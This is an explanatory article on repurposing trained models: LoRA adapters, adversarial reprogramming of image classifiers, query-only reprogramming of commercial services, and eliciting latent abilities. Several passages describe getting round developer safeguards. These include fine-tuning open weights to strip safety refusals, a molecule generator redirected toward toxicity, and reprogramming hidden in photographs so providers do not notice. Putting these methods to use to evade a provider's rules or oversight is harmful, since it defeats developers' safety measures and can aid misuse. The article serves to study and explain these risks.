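# Repurposing trained AI models for tasks their developers did not intend

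## What it means to give a trained network a new task

Repurposing a trained AI model means getting it to do a task other than the one its developers trained it for. The original task is called the source task, and the new one is called the target task. Developers usually welcome repurposing. A hospital may train a general image model a little further on its own X-rays, and a company may adapt a general language model for its help desk. But people can use the same techniques to make a model do something its developers never considered, or considered and ruled out.

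### Weights, training and tuning

A neural network passes data through layers of small processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the network does with any input. A large language model has billions of them. In training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the right one, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. An edge detector is useful for many tasks besides the one that produced it, which is one reason repurposing works.

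Developers of large models train them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Fine-tuning then continues the training from the pretrained weights, using a smaller set of examples. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why most people prefer to start from somebody else's model.

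Safety tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse or redirect harmful requests. Developers train the model on examples of suitable answers, or they have people judge its answers and reward the kind those people prefer. Both methods change the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. They add no separate safeguard, so anyone who can change the weights can train the model further toward a different aim. A developer may also run a filter that screens requests and answers, but the filter is separate software, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

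### Changing the inputs, adding a part, changing the weights

Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, distinguish methods that alter the model to suit the task from methods that alter the task to suit the model. Input reprogramming alters the task. The model stays frozen, which means that its weights do not change at all, and the person repurposing it adds a step before the network and a step after it. With F for the frozen network and x for an input from the target task, the notation of *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) gives

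h_out(F(h_in(x))).

Here h_in converts x into an input the network F can accept, F processes it as it would any other input, and h_out converts F's output into an answer to the target task.

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced the method in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, using simple functions for both outer steps. Their h_in placed a small picture in the middle of a large one and filled the border with a learned pattern, called the program, that was the same for every picture. Their h_out was a fixed label mapping, a rule that assigns each answer in the target task to one or more of the classifier's existing labels, even if the answer and labels are unrelated. Training consisted of adjusting the program until the classifier gave the right labels. They used this method to make image classifiers count squares.

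Chen (2022) assumes in *Model Reprogramming* that the target inputs are no larger than the source inputs and that the target task has no more labels than the source task, so a model can take on a simpler task than its original one but perhaps not a more complex one. Only a small program needs training, and for an image model it has at most about as many trainable parameters as the image has pixel values. Ye and colleagues point out that this number depends on the data and hardly at all on the size of the model.

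Elsayed and colleagues used the network's weights to learn their programs, because the usual training algorithm traces the error back through the network to find out how each pixel should change. Running a finished program requires much less access, since the user only adds the pattern to each input and reads off the label. Chen describes how to learn a program without the weights by sending in slightly different versions of it, comparing the outputs, and estimating from the differences which changes help. Both stages are therefore possible with query-only access, which any customer of an online AI service has: the ability to send inputs and see outputs without seeing or changing the weights.

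Ye and colleagues place ordinary prompting in the same family. A written instruction, or a few worked examples placed before a question, also changes the input and leaves the weights alone, but a person writes the addition rather than an algorithm training it. Prompt tuning, a related method, inserts trained numbers inside the network, either just after it has converted words into lists of numbers or in later layers. Users cannot access either place through an ordinary text interface.

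An adapter is a small trained addition to a frozen model. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A network keeps its weights in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices, and a layer does its work by multiplying its input by such a matrix. LoRA leaves the matrix W as it is and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, so that the layer computes with

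W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and whoever builds the adapter chooses a small value for r. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of an adapter as its rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. A rank-8 adapter for this matrix therefore has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many as the matrix itself.

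Hu and colleagues tried this on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020. A fully fine-tuned copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Their adapter, which had rank 4 and was applied to only some of the matrices, takes up 35 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth as much. The user still needs the original model to run the adapter, but the original and a hundred adapters together take up roughly 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Quality did not suffer on the tasks they tried. On GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tests, the smaller language model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with a LoRA adapter of 0.3 million numbers, compared with 86.4 in earlier published results from retraining all 125 million weights.

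Fine-tuning in the full sense changes some or all of the model's own weights. It is the most flexible of these methods and requires the most computing resources. For GPT-3, training took 1.2 terabytes of chip memory with full fine-tuning and 350 gigabytes with LoRA. The distinction between an adapter and full fine-tuning is not sharp, however, because an adapter can be merged into the weights by computing W + BA once, storing the sum, and discarding the two thin matrices. The merged model has the same form as any fine-tuned model and runs just as fast. Someone who has kept A and B can subtract their product to recover the original.

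Fine-tuning a model or training an adapter for it usually requires having the weights. The exception is a service in which the developer runs the training on the customer's examples, which lets the developer inspect the examples and decline the job. The developer has no such opportunity with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. This is the practical difference between the two forms of release that Bengio and colleagues describe, downloadable weights and access only through an interface.

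### Two senses of "unintended"

A target task may be unintended because the developer never planned for it, or because the developer forbids it through a licence, a usage policy or safety tuning. Using an image classifier trained on photographs to count squares is unintended in the first sense, and nobody would have a reason to mind unless it ran up computing costs on someone else's service. Fine-tuning a chat model until it stops refusing harmful requests is unintended in the second, stronger sense. The technique may be the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from the mathematics whether the developer forbids the task.

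The best-known example of giving a model a forbidden task was a deliberate demonstration by a drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland had invited the company to speak about possible misuse of its field's software. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), which reports on the resulting article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the company took a program that proposes new molecules and changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. The program generated 40,000 candidates within hours (under six, according to a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*), but nobody made any of them.

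The 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic. Nobody synthesised or tested any of them, so nobody knows how accurate the predictions were. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such a system and how many candidates the search then produces. That is a narrower finding than the discovery of 40,000 poisons, but it is still serious. The software needed some estimate of what makes a molecule toxic in order to avoid toxic molecules, and this safety feature also made it possible to search for them.

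The case also shows how a task can move from one sense of "unintended" to the other. The company's researchers wrote of possible misuse that "The thought had never previously struck us". They had no rule against this use because they had never imagined it, although they would certainly have forbidden it if asked. King's College London lists, among the researchers' recommendations, letting outsiders query published models through a public interface, with code and data available on request. This helps against someone who needs to alter the scoring inside a system, but it does less against input reprogramming, which can be done with queries alone.

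### Bringing out an ability and teaching one

The company did not have to teach its software anything about toxicity. In other cases, the person repurposing a model must supply an ability that the model lacks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one. The difference matters a good deal for safety, because a person with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data and computing, while teaching a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier. The two cases can be hard to tell apart by testing, since a model that has an ability but does not show it scores the same as a model that never had it.

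Donoway and colleagues propose to tell them apart by measuring how much information the model absorbs in fine-tuning. Suppose the model meets the training examples one at a time. Before it trains on example number i, it gives the correct answer some probability p_i, and the cost of that answer is −log₂ p_i bits. A correct answer that the model thought certain costs nothing; one that it thought as likely as a coin landing heads costs one bit. Let L be the average cost per answer, on new examples, once training has finished. The excess description length, or EDL, is then

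EDL = Σ (−log₂ p_i − L),

summed over all the training examples. It counts the surprise that training removed.

In a hypothetical case, two models answer a yes-or-no task at random, so each answer takes one bit to encode. After fine-tuning, both are nearly always right, so L is close to zero. One model becomes accurate after five examples and has absorbed about five bits. The other keeps guessing for 5,000 examples before it becomes accurate, and has absorbed about 5,000 bits. Their scores before and after fine-tuning are the same, but the first model almost certainly had the ability already. Counting examples would be a cruder test than counting bits, because a long worked answer can contain many more bits than a yes or a no. Training on random answers leaves the EDL near zero, because it does not help the model predict new ones.

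*Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to several families of language models, reports that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen numbers in a model recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The rank-8 adapter worked out above has 65,536 numbers for one matrix alone, so it has ample room to bring out an ability. A small adapter can be expected to fall short of full fine-tuning when there is much to teach. Consistent with this, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, reports that even low-rank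 adapters do as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a reward that carries little information.

*Bits That Count* tested arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and similar tasks, so applying its findings to dangerous abilities is an extrapolation. If the findings do apply, the right safeguards depend on whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but has been trained to refuse to use it. If the model lacks the ability, the data, computing power and expertise needed to teach it are a barrier to misuse. Before releasing the weights, the developer can try to estimate how much of each someone would need. If the model already has the ability, anyone with the weights can get past the refusals with little effort, so the developer must either withhold the weights or address the ability itself, for instance by keeping the relevant material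 out of pretraining. An examiner who wants to know whether the ability is missing also needs to try some training, because a model that fails a dangerous task when merely asked may succeed after a handful of training examples.

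## Image classifiers made to count squares

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers often use to train such networks, has 1,000 labels, including white shark and ostrich. None of the labels is a number, and a network can learn all of them without counting anything. Elsayed and colleagues made six ImageNet classifiers count squares without changing their weights. Their experiment was the first of its kind and is still the easiest to follow, because it has only three parts: a small picture, a coloured frame around it, and a list matching labels to numbers.

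### The frame and how it is trained

Each picture in the counting task was 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares with black edges. The squares were nine pixels across and placed at random on a grid with 16 positions. The picture sat in the centre of a 299 by 299 pixel image, and the program filled the rest. The first ten labels on ImageNet's list stood for the counts one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

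The program P has the formula

P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W is a table of 299 × 299 × 3 adjustable numbers, one for each of the three colour values of each pixel. The mask, M, is a table of the same shape, with 0 in the centre, where the small picture sits, and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values the classifiers accept. Since tanh(0) is 0, the program P adds nothing to the centre. The classifier receives X = x̃ + P, where x̃ is the small picture padded with zeros to full size. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the frame easier to see, and the method also works with a program that covers the whole image.

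The full image has 299² = 89,401 pixels and the small picture covers 36² = 1,296 of them, which leaves 88,105 for the frame. Each frame pixel has three colour values, so the frame has 264,315 trainable numbers.

Training looks for the W that makes the classifier give the right labels. Write ℓ(y) for the ImageNet label that stands for the count y. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the training pictures, is

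−log Pr(ℓ(y) | X) + λ‖W‖².

The first term falls as the classifier gives the right label a higher probability. The second term is a small constant λ (0.01 for counting) multiplied by the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W, which are the only values that training adjusts. This term penalises large values, so that the program is less likely to fit chance features of the training pictures.

Training the program for each classifier took 60,000 to 100,000 steps on four graphics processors, or between 4.8 and 20 million pictures in all. Running the finished program requires almost no computing from the user, because the classifier does nearly all of it.

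### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each combination of network and task. Besides counting squares, they tried classifying images from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test pictures. Guessing would score about 10% in every column.

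| Network | Squares | Digits | Digits with shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

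The counting scores are the highest, but they are the weakest evidence that a program generalises. With 16 positions and at most ten squares, only 58,650 pictures are possible, and training on millions of random draws must have covered nearly all of them. Each square also changes the picture's total brightness by the same amount, so a network can get the count right without picking out individual squares. The experiment shows that a frame can make a frozen classifier sort these pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues did not test whether the same frame would work for squares of another size.

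The digit results are better evidence because the test used handwritten digits that were absent from the training data. For all six networks, test accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of training accuracy.

CIFAR-10 was harder, with scores of 59 to 69%. These are far above guessing, but Elsayed and colleagues considered them close to the scores of plain networks with no special structure for handling images. They could not tell whether no frame could do better or whether the training algorithm had failed to find one that could. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) compares ways of mapping the labels for frozen ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and eleven other datasets, both with a frame around the picture and with a pattern laid over it.

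To test whether the programs relied on the classifier's existing detectors for edges and curves, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits, which destroys every edge and curve but keeps the pixel values. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, and for four of the six networks it was higher than with ordinary digits, so the programs did not need digits to resemble photographs. Digits are an easy case, however, because the brightness of particular pixels is already a good clue to which digit it is.

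Elsayed and colleagues also tried to hide the reprogramming. On Inception V3, digit programs still worked, though less accurately, when the frame was much smaller and when its pixel values were nearly invisible. Finally, they scrambled the digit, made both digit and program faint, and added them to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The result looks very much like the original, and the network still classified the hidden digit, again less accurately.

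### Why a standard defence does not help

By 2018 it was well known that a slight change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier misclassify it. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. The usual defence, adversarial training, is to include them in the training data with their correct labels. Elsayed and colleagues took an Inception V3 network that had gone through adversarial training and reprogrammed it to read digits. It scored 97.52%, compared with 97.53% for the version without this training.

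"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" suggests three likely reasons why adversarial training gave little protection, but does not test them. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes, whereas a reprogramming frame may use the full range of pixel values and, around a 28-pixel digit, takes up 99% of the image. The training also uses altered versions of photographs from the source task, and what a network learns from those may not extend to digits. Finally, the training is meant to prevent particular mistakes, but a digit inside a coloured frame has no correct ImageNet label to preserve.

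This result bears on a broader claim by Ye and colleagues, who argue in their survey that reprogramming is possible because networks are sensitive to their inputs, which most researchers treat as a weakness. If they are right, reprogramming must rely on more than the sensitivity to tiny changes that adversarial training reduces. A classifier must also be sensitive to large changes, because it has to give different labels to different pictures.

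### Why the network must be nonlinear

The program is the same for every picture, so it may seem odd that it can change what the network does with each one. In a purely linear model it could not. Suppose a model multiplies every input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With x for the picture and θ for the program, the output is

v_x · x + v_θ · θ.

The second term is the same for every picture. The program can therefore make the model favour one answer over another by raising or lowering the output equally for all pictures, but it cannot change v_x, the weights that determine how the model handles the picture itself. Elsayed and colleagues use this to show that reprogramming depends on nonlinear behaviour, unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker can find by treating the network as if it were linear.

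The nonlinearity in many networks passes on a unit's input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Take a unit that computes max(0, 3x + 5θ), where x lies between −1 and 1. If the program sets θ to 1, the sum is always positive and the unit outputs 3x + 5, which varies with the picture. If the program sets θ to −1, the sum is always negative and the unit outputs zero whatever the picture. Adding a constant to the input can therefore switch units on and off, which changes the function of the picture that the network computes.

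### Whether the network has to be trained

A network with random weights also has many different units, so it might serve as well as a trained one if a program works by selecting among units. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with digits on untrained copies of their six networks. The programs were difficult to train, and five of the networks reached only 10 to 45% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the task on which a network was trained matters for reprogramming. But the sixth untrained network, ResNet V2 50, reached 93.3%, and they noted that the others might have failed for a simple reason, such as random weights that were too large or too small.

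Matthias Englert and Ranko Lazić of the University of Warwick took up the question in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*. They began with a proof about a small network that has one layer of k units and a single output:

N(x) = Σ a_j · max(0, w_j · x).

Here x is a picture with d pixels, w_j holds the weights of unit j, and a_j determines whether the unit pushes the output up or down. All the weights are random. In the target task, the output should be positive for noisy copies of a fixed black-and-white pattern and negative for noisy copies of the same pattern with black and white swapped.

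A unit is helpful if it responds to the pattern and raises the output, or responds to the negative and lowers it. Otherwise it is unhelpful. In a random network, about half the units are helpful, and the effects of the two kinds tend to cancel. A program p adds the constant w_j · p to the input of unit j. Englert and Lazić choose p so that this constant is zero for every helpful unit and −√(d/u) for every unhelpful one, where u is the number of unhelpful units. This gives one equation per unit, and a suitable p exists if there are at least as many pixels as units. The unhelpful units then output zero, and the helpful ones are unaffected.

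For example, if a picture has 10,000 pixels, each −1 or 1, and a network has 100 units, 50 of them unhelpful, the program lowers the input to each unhelpful unit by √(10,000/50), or about 14. Because the proof scales the random weights to keep a unit's input typically about 1 in size, the lowered input is hardly ever positive.

Englert and Lazić proved that the expected accuracy gets arbitrarily close to 100% as the number of pixels grows, within limits on the pictures' noise and the size of their pixel values. Wider networks allow for noisier pictures. The proof constructs a good program from full knowledge of the weights and the pattern, but it does not show that ordinary training would find one. The program also covers the whole picture instead of framing it.

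In Englert and Lazić's experiments with realistic networks, a mundane technical detail explained much of the difference between trained and untrained networks. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which use an average and a variance recorded during training to shift and rescale signals into a usable range. In an untrained network, these are still at their default values of 0 and 1, which leave the signals unchanged, as if the layers were missing. Englert and Lazić passed a single batch of 50 images of random noise through each untrained network so that the layers could record their values, then froze everything. No weights changed, and no network was given a digit or a photograph before the search for a program began.

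Five of six untrained networks averaged between 88.8% and 91.8% accuracy on MNIST when the digit was enlarged to full size and blended into the program at a weight of about 4.6%. The sixth, ResNet-152V2, averaged 72.0%. Finding one program took 30 to 90 minutes on a desktop computer with two graphics cards.

Blending worked better than framing, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Elsayed and colleagues. But Englert and Lazić also tried frames, including some in which the digit took up about a tenth of the image's width, nearly the same proportion as in the 2018 experiment. With those frames, untrained Inception V3 averaged 77.3%, compared with 45.4% in 2018, and ResNet-101V2 averaged 78.3%, compared with 17.6%. ResNet-152V2 reached only 33.6%, and its results varied widely because some trials produced a working program and others did not. The poor scaling of signals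 therefore explains much of the failure of untrained networks, though trained networks still performed better and more reliably with a frame.

Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. They considered the same kind of two-layer network, trained endlessly in extremely small steps on two classes that are easy to separate. Examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions, and examples of different classes do not. Under these conditions, every unit ends up detecting the first class, the second class or nothing. A program can raise or lower the output of the two kinds of detector, but it no longer has a variety of units to choose from. If the target pattern runs against the direction the network has learned, the network gets nearly all pictures of one class wrong, whichever detector the program favours. Accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than guessing.

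This applies to half of all possible target patterns when the label mapping is chosen in advance. Someone who sees the target task first can swap the two labels to move the task into the other half, which the proof does not cover. Englert and Lazić left it to later experiments to test whether long training has this effect on realistic networks.

A more recent experiment seems to support the opposite side, but it allowed far fewer input changes than a frame does. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) took two small networks trained to read upright digits and had them tell odd digits from even ones in pictures turned by 90 degrees. The program could only apply one of four rotations to the picture and assign "odd" or "even" to each of the ten digits. Both networks misclassified less than 1% of test pictures, and 50 examples were enough to find the right rotation.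 Untrained networks misclassified 44% and 51%, close to guessing. However, a choice of four rotations gives hardly any room to select among a random network's units, while a frame has hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers. When the program has less freedom, the frozen network must already be able to do more of the target task.

Ye, Chen and Liu also give an exact account of the error that remains however many examples are available, which has two parts. The first occurs when the network gives the same label to pictures that need different answers. No label mapping can separate them again, so a better program is needed. The second occurs when the labels keep the pictures apart but the permitted mappings cannot translate them correctly, so a better mapping is needed. In the digit experiment, the first network still got 40% of pictures wrong after 3,200 examples when rotation was not allowed,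 and 36% when rotation was allowed but the mapping could only divide the digits into low and high. More data would not have helped in either case.

### Predicting which networks will work

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, looked for a measurable property that separates successful reprogramming from failed attempts. They were puzzled that ImageNet classifiers could be reprogrammed with a frame to classify MNIST digits, while a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits could not, even though its original task was much more similar.

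Their explanation starts from gradients. For each target picture, the gradient g_i lists how the error would change with each pixel of the frame, so it indicates which way to change the frame for that picture. A program has to serve all pictures at once and can only follow the average gradient g. If the pictures call for conflicting changes, the average is small and the program achieves little. Zheng and colleagues measure agreement by

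r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. Suppose a frame has two pixels and there are two pictures, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average gradient is (1, 0), with a sum of 1, and each separate gradient has a sum of 3, so r is 1/3. The pictures agree about the first pixel and cancel out on the second. If both gradients were (1, 2), r would be 1.

The experiments covered 14 combinations of network, source task and target task. Two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and EfficientNet, reached 97 to 98% on Chinese digits and about 90% on MNIST. Networks trained on MNIST reached 45 to 49% on Chinese digits, and networks trained on Chinese digits reached only 19 to 22% on MNIST. After the program was trained, r and accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. A larger frame also helped, though less. With AlexNet on MNIST, accuracy rose from 76.5% with the smallest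 frame to 90.1% with the largest. The network's performance on the target task before any program was added made no difference.

Englert and Lazić object that this does not predict anything. Agreement among gradients after training is known only once someone has trained the program, and by then its accuracy is known too. Zheng and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and agreement measured before the program is trained. The two networks trained on Chinese digits had by far the highest agreement at that point, about 92%, but then failed on MNIST.

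The linear argument suggests why. Before training, the networks gave most of the target pictures the same one or few labels. The gradients then agree because nearly every picture needs the same correction, away from those labels. A program can apply this uniform correction even to a linear model, but the correction does not help distinguish a 3 from an 8. A measure taken at the start can therefore easily miss the nonlinear effects on which reprogramming depends.

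Later work on batch normalisation also changes how Zheng and colleagues' results for untrained networks can be interpreted. They found that an untrained EfficientNet got 11.8% on MNIST, the same as its score without a program. Englert and Lazić set the normalisation layers first and got 88.5% from an untrained EfficientNet with a frame.

In *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) also try to explain why good classifiers tend to be easier to reprogram. They consider the earlier theory, including the two-layer proof, too restricted to explain what happens in practice. They treat networks as extremely wide, which makes the mathematics tractable, and compare the network's responses to every pair of examples. If the responses are distinct enough, the error on the training examples can be close to zero, and under certain assumptions the same property of the source network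 makes both the source task and the target task easy to fit. They acknowledge that one of these assumptions cannot be checked in practice. Their experiments with frames give little evidence for or against this explanation, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 7 and 16%, about the level of guessing. The frames were far smaller than the ones from 2018, with only 1,344 trainable numbers surrounding pictures inside 32-pixel images.

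No dependable test predicts whether a given program will work on a given network. The evidence fits a rough rule that a program needs a network whose units respond in many different ways and whose signals stay in a usable range. Training on ImageNet produces both properties, and random weights with suitable normalisation come fairly close. Training on a small, simple task may reduce the variety of responses. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that their networks trained on digits learned too simple a function. The collapse into two detectors in Englert and Lazić's proof is an extreme case of this loss of variety. If this is right, what a network was trained to recognise matters less than how varied its responses are. A developer could hardly make a general classifier resistant to reprogramming by reducing that variety, because the classifier's usefulness also depends on it.

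### The harms foreseen in 2018

Elsayed and colleagues presented reprogramming as an attack, and the most direct harm they foresaw was the theft of computing resources. In their example, an attacker reprograms an online photo service's classifier to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The attacker could then open accounts for sending spam, while the service paid for most of the computation.

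Such theft would rarely be worthwhile for tasks as small as those Elsayed and colleagues tested. They had the networks' weights and several graphics processors, and anyone with those could train an ordinary network to read digits. They expected the danger to grow with more flexible networks, especially those that process a sequence step by step and keep a memory. If an attacker could find inputs that make such a network carry out a few elementary operations, such as adding one to a counter, the attacker might be able to combine them to perform any computation. Elsayed and colleagues compared this to "weird machines", a computer security term for systems that run an attacker's code when given carefully crafted inputs. Even then, the attacker would control only what the network computes and would not gain access to the computer running it.

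Beyond theft, they considered the major danger to be someone using a provider's model for a task that the provider's rules forbid. They also mentioned AI assistants being turned into spies or spam bots. It matters little here whether the attacker could have done the computation more cheaply elsewhere, because the provider objects to the task itself.

Such a breach would also be hard to notice. The provider sees images arriving and ordinary labels going back, and only the user knows that "ostrich" means ten squares. A coloured frame might arouse suspicion, but the version hidden in a photograph would be much less likely to. In 2018, learning a program still required the network's weights, which commercial providers normally keep private. Two years later, other researchers learned programs through paid services without access to the weights.

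## Content-moderation services made to classify brain scans

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, reprogrammed image classifiers that they could reach only through online services. Two of the services, from Clarifai, screen pictures for content such as nudity, drugs and gore. The third, from Microsoft, ran a model that recognises traffic signs. After the researchers added a learned frame around each brain scan, all three services could distinguish people with autism from people without it somewhat better than by guessing. Elsayed and colleagues had presented reprogramming as an attack, but Tsai and colleagues paid for their queries and offered the method as a way to learn from scarce medical data.

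The scans came from a research collection covering 503 people with autism and 531 without. Each is a grid of 200 by 200 cells rather than a picture of a brain, and the value of a cell shows how closely the activity of two brain regions is correlated.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The program is a frame of the same form as the one for counting squares. A customer of an online service does not have the network's weights, so they cannot compute exactly how the error changes with each number in W, the table behind the frame. They have to estimate this gradient.

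Let f(W) be the error with the current program. The customer picks a random direction U, a list of d numbers with total length 1, where d is how many numbers W contains. The customer then moves W a small distance β in that direction, queries the service again, and computes

g = d · [(f(W + βU) − f(W)) / β] · U.

The fraction is the slope of the error in direction U. If the error rises along U, training moves W the other way. The slope in one direction doesn't give the slope in others, so Tsai and colleagues averaged g over q random directions. They included the factor d because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

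Suppose W has only two numbers and the true gradient is (3, 1). Stepping along the first number gives a slope of 3 and an estimate of 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). Stepping along the second gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of (0, 2). The two estimates average to (3, 1), the true gradient.

The estimate is much rougher for a real frame. A 200 by 200 picture inside a 299 by 299 image leaves 148,203 numbers to train, and Tsai and colleagues used at most 25 directions per estimate on the commercial services. Training can still progress because the random errors in successive estimates tend to cancel, while the useful part adds up.

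Each training scan requires q + 1 queries, one with the current program and one for each of the q directions. On the Microsoft service, accuracy was 48% with one direction (no better than guessing), 62% with five and about 68% with ten. The run with ten directions took 10,230 queries, or 11 for each of the 930 training scans, so the program was trained in a single pass through the data.

The method depends on the service returning confidence scores. If it returned only the top label, a small step in W would usually leave the label unchanged, and the estimated slope would be zero.

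### Averaging several labels

In the square-counting experiment, each count had one ImageNet label. Tsai and colleagues gave each answer several labels and averaged their probabilities. If "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" stand for autism and receive probabilities of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.03, the score for autism is 0.13. The prediction is the answer with the higher score.

To choose the groups of labels, the researchers ran the scans through the classifier without a trained program and noted which labels it gave to each class. They then assigned each class the labels its scans had received most often. On a local network, this raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over random assignment. On the commercial services, they assigned labels at random to save the cost of the extra queries.

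They also changed the error measure so that training concentrates on the pictures the program still gets wrong. They multiplied the usual error, −log h, by (1 − h)², where h is the score of the correct answer. A picture whose correct answer already scores 0.9 then gets a hundredth of its usual weight. This change added another 3 to 5 points.

### Results on a local network and on paid services

Tsai and colleagues first tried the method on downloaded ImageNet classifiers, using only their outputs. ResNet-50 classified 70.3% of the autism scans correctly, averaged over ten divisions of the data into training and test sets. A program trained with full access to the weights reached 73.0%, so estimating the gradient lowered accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points.

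Fine-tuning the same network reached only 52.9%. Answering "no autism" every time would score 51.4%, so the fine-tuned network had learned almost nothing. Fine-tuning can probably do better, since two methods that other researchers had designed for these data scored 65.4% and 69.4%. Tsai and colleagues report only one learning rate and one training length for fine-tuning, so the large gap may be due more to those settings than to the two approaches themselves.

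The table shows the best result for each pairing of commercial service and task.

| Service | Labels | New task | Queries | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, adult content | 2 | Autism | 24,000 | 65.70% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | 5 | Autism | 23,800 | 67.32% | $23.04 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | Autism | 10,230 | 67.80% | $20.46 |
| Clarifai, moderation | 5 | Retinopathy | 26,400 | 72.75% | $31.68 |

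The autism test set for the services had only 104 scans, so 67.32% means about 70 correct answers. The standard error is √(0.673 × 0.327 / 104), or 4.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 76%. The result is clearly better than guessing, but too imprecise to rank the three services or compare them with the published methods. For the Microsoft service, Tsai and colleagues report 67.80% in their table and 69.15% in their text, an unexplained difference of one or two scans.

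None of these classifiers would be useful for screening. The local ResNet-50 version recognised about 70% of the people with autism and cleared about 73% of the others. Tsai and colleagues put the prevalence of autism at about 1%. At that rate, only one in 40 of the people it flagged would have autism.

The retinopathy score may not indicate success, even though it is the highest of the four. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and the task is to grade photographs of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4. The photographs came from a Kaggle competition whose training set has 35,126 images, 25,810 of them graded 0. Answering "no disease" every time would therefore score 73.5% on a test set with the same balance, slightly more than the reprogrammed service scored.

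Tsai and colleagues do not report how many of their 2,400 test images belong to each grade. If the grades were equally common, guessing would score 20% and 72.75% would be impressive. However, a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch on this task scored 73.44%, which hints that the grades were not equally common. A network that always answered "no disease" would get almost exactly that score on a test set with Kaggle's balance. Without the class counts, the 72.75% is not evidence that the reprogramming worked.

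### Too few examples and too little information

Better gradient estimates would not remove every error. Ye, Chen and Liu analyse both the error that comes from having too few examples and the error that remains however many examples are available.

With few examples, training may settle on a program and label mapping that fit the training pictures by chance. For a program that adds a pattern to the input, and for certain kinds of source network, Ye, Chen and Liu prove that the number of examples needed is at most of the order of

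(c·p + m) / ε²,

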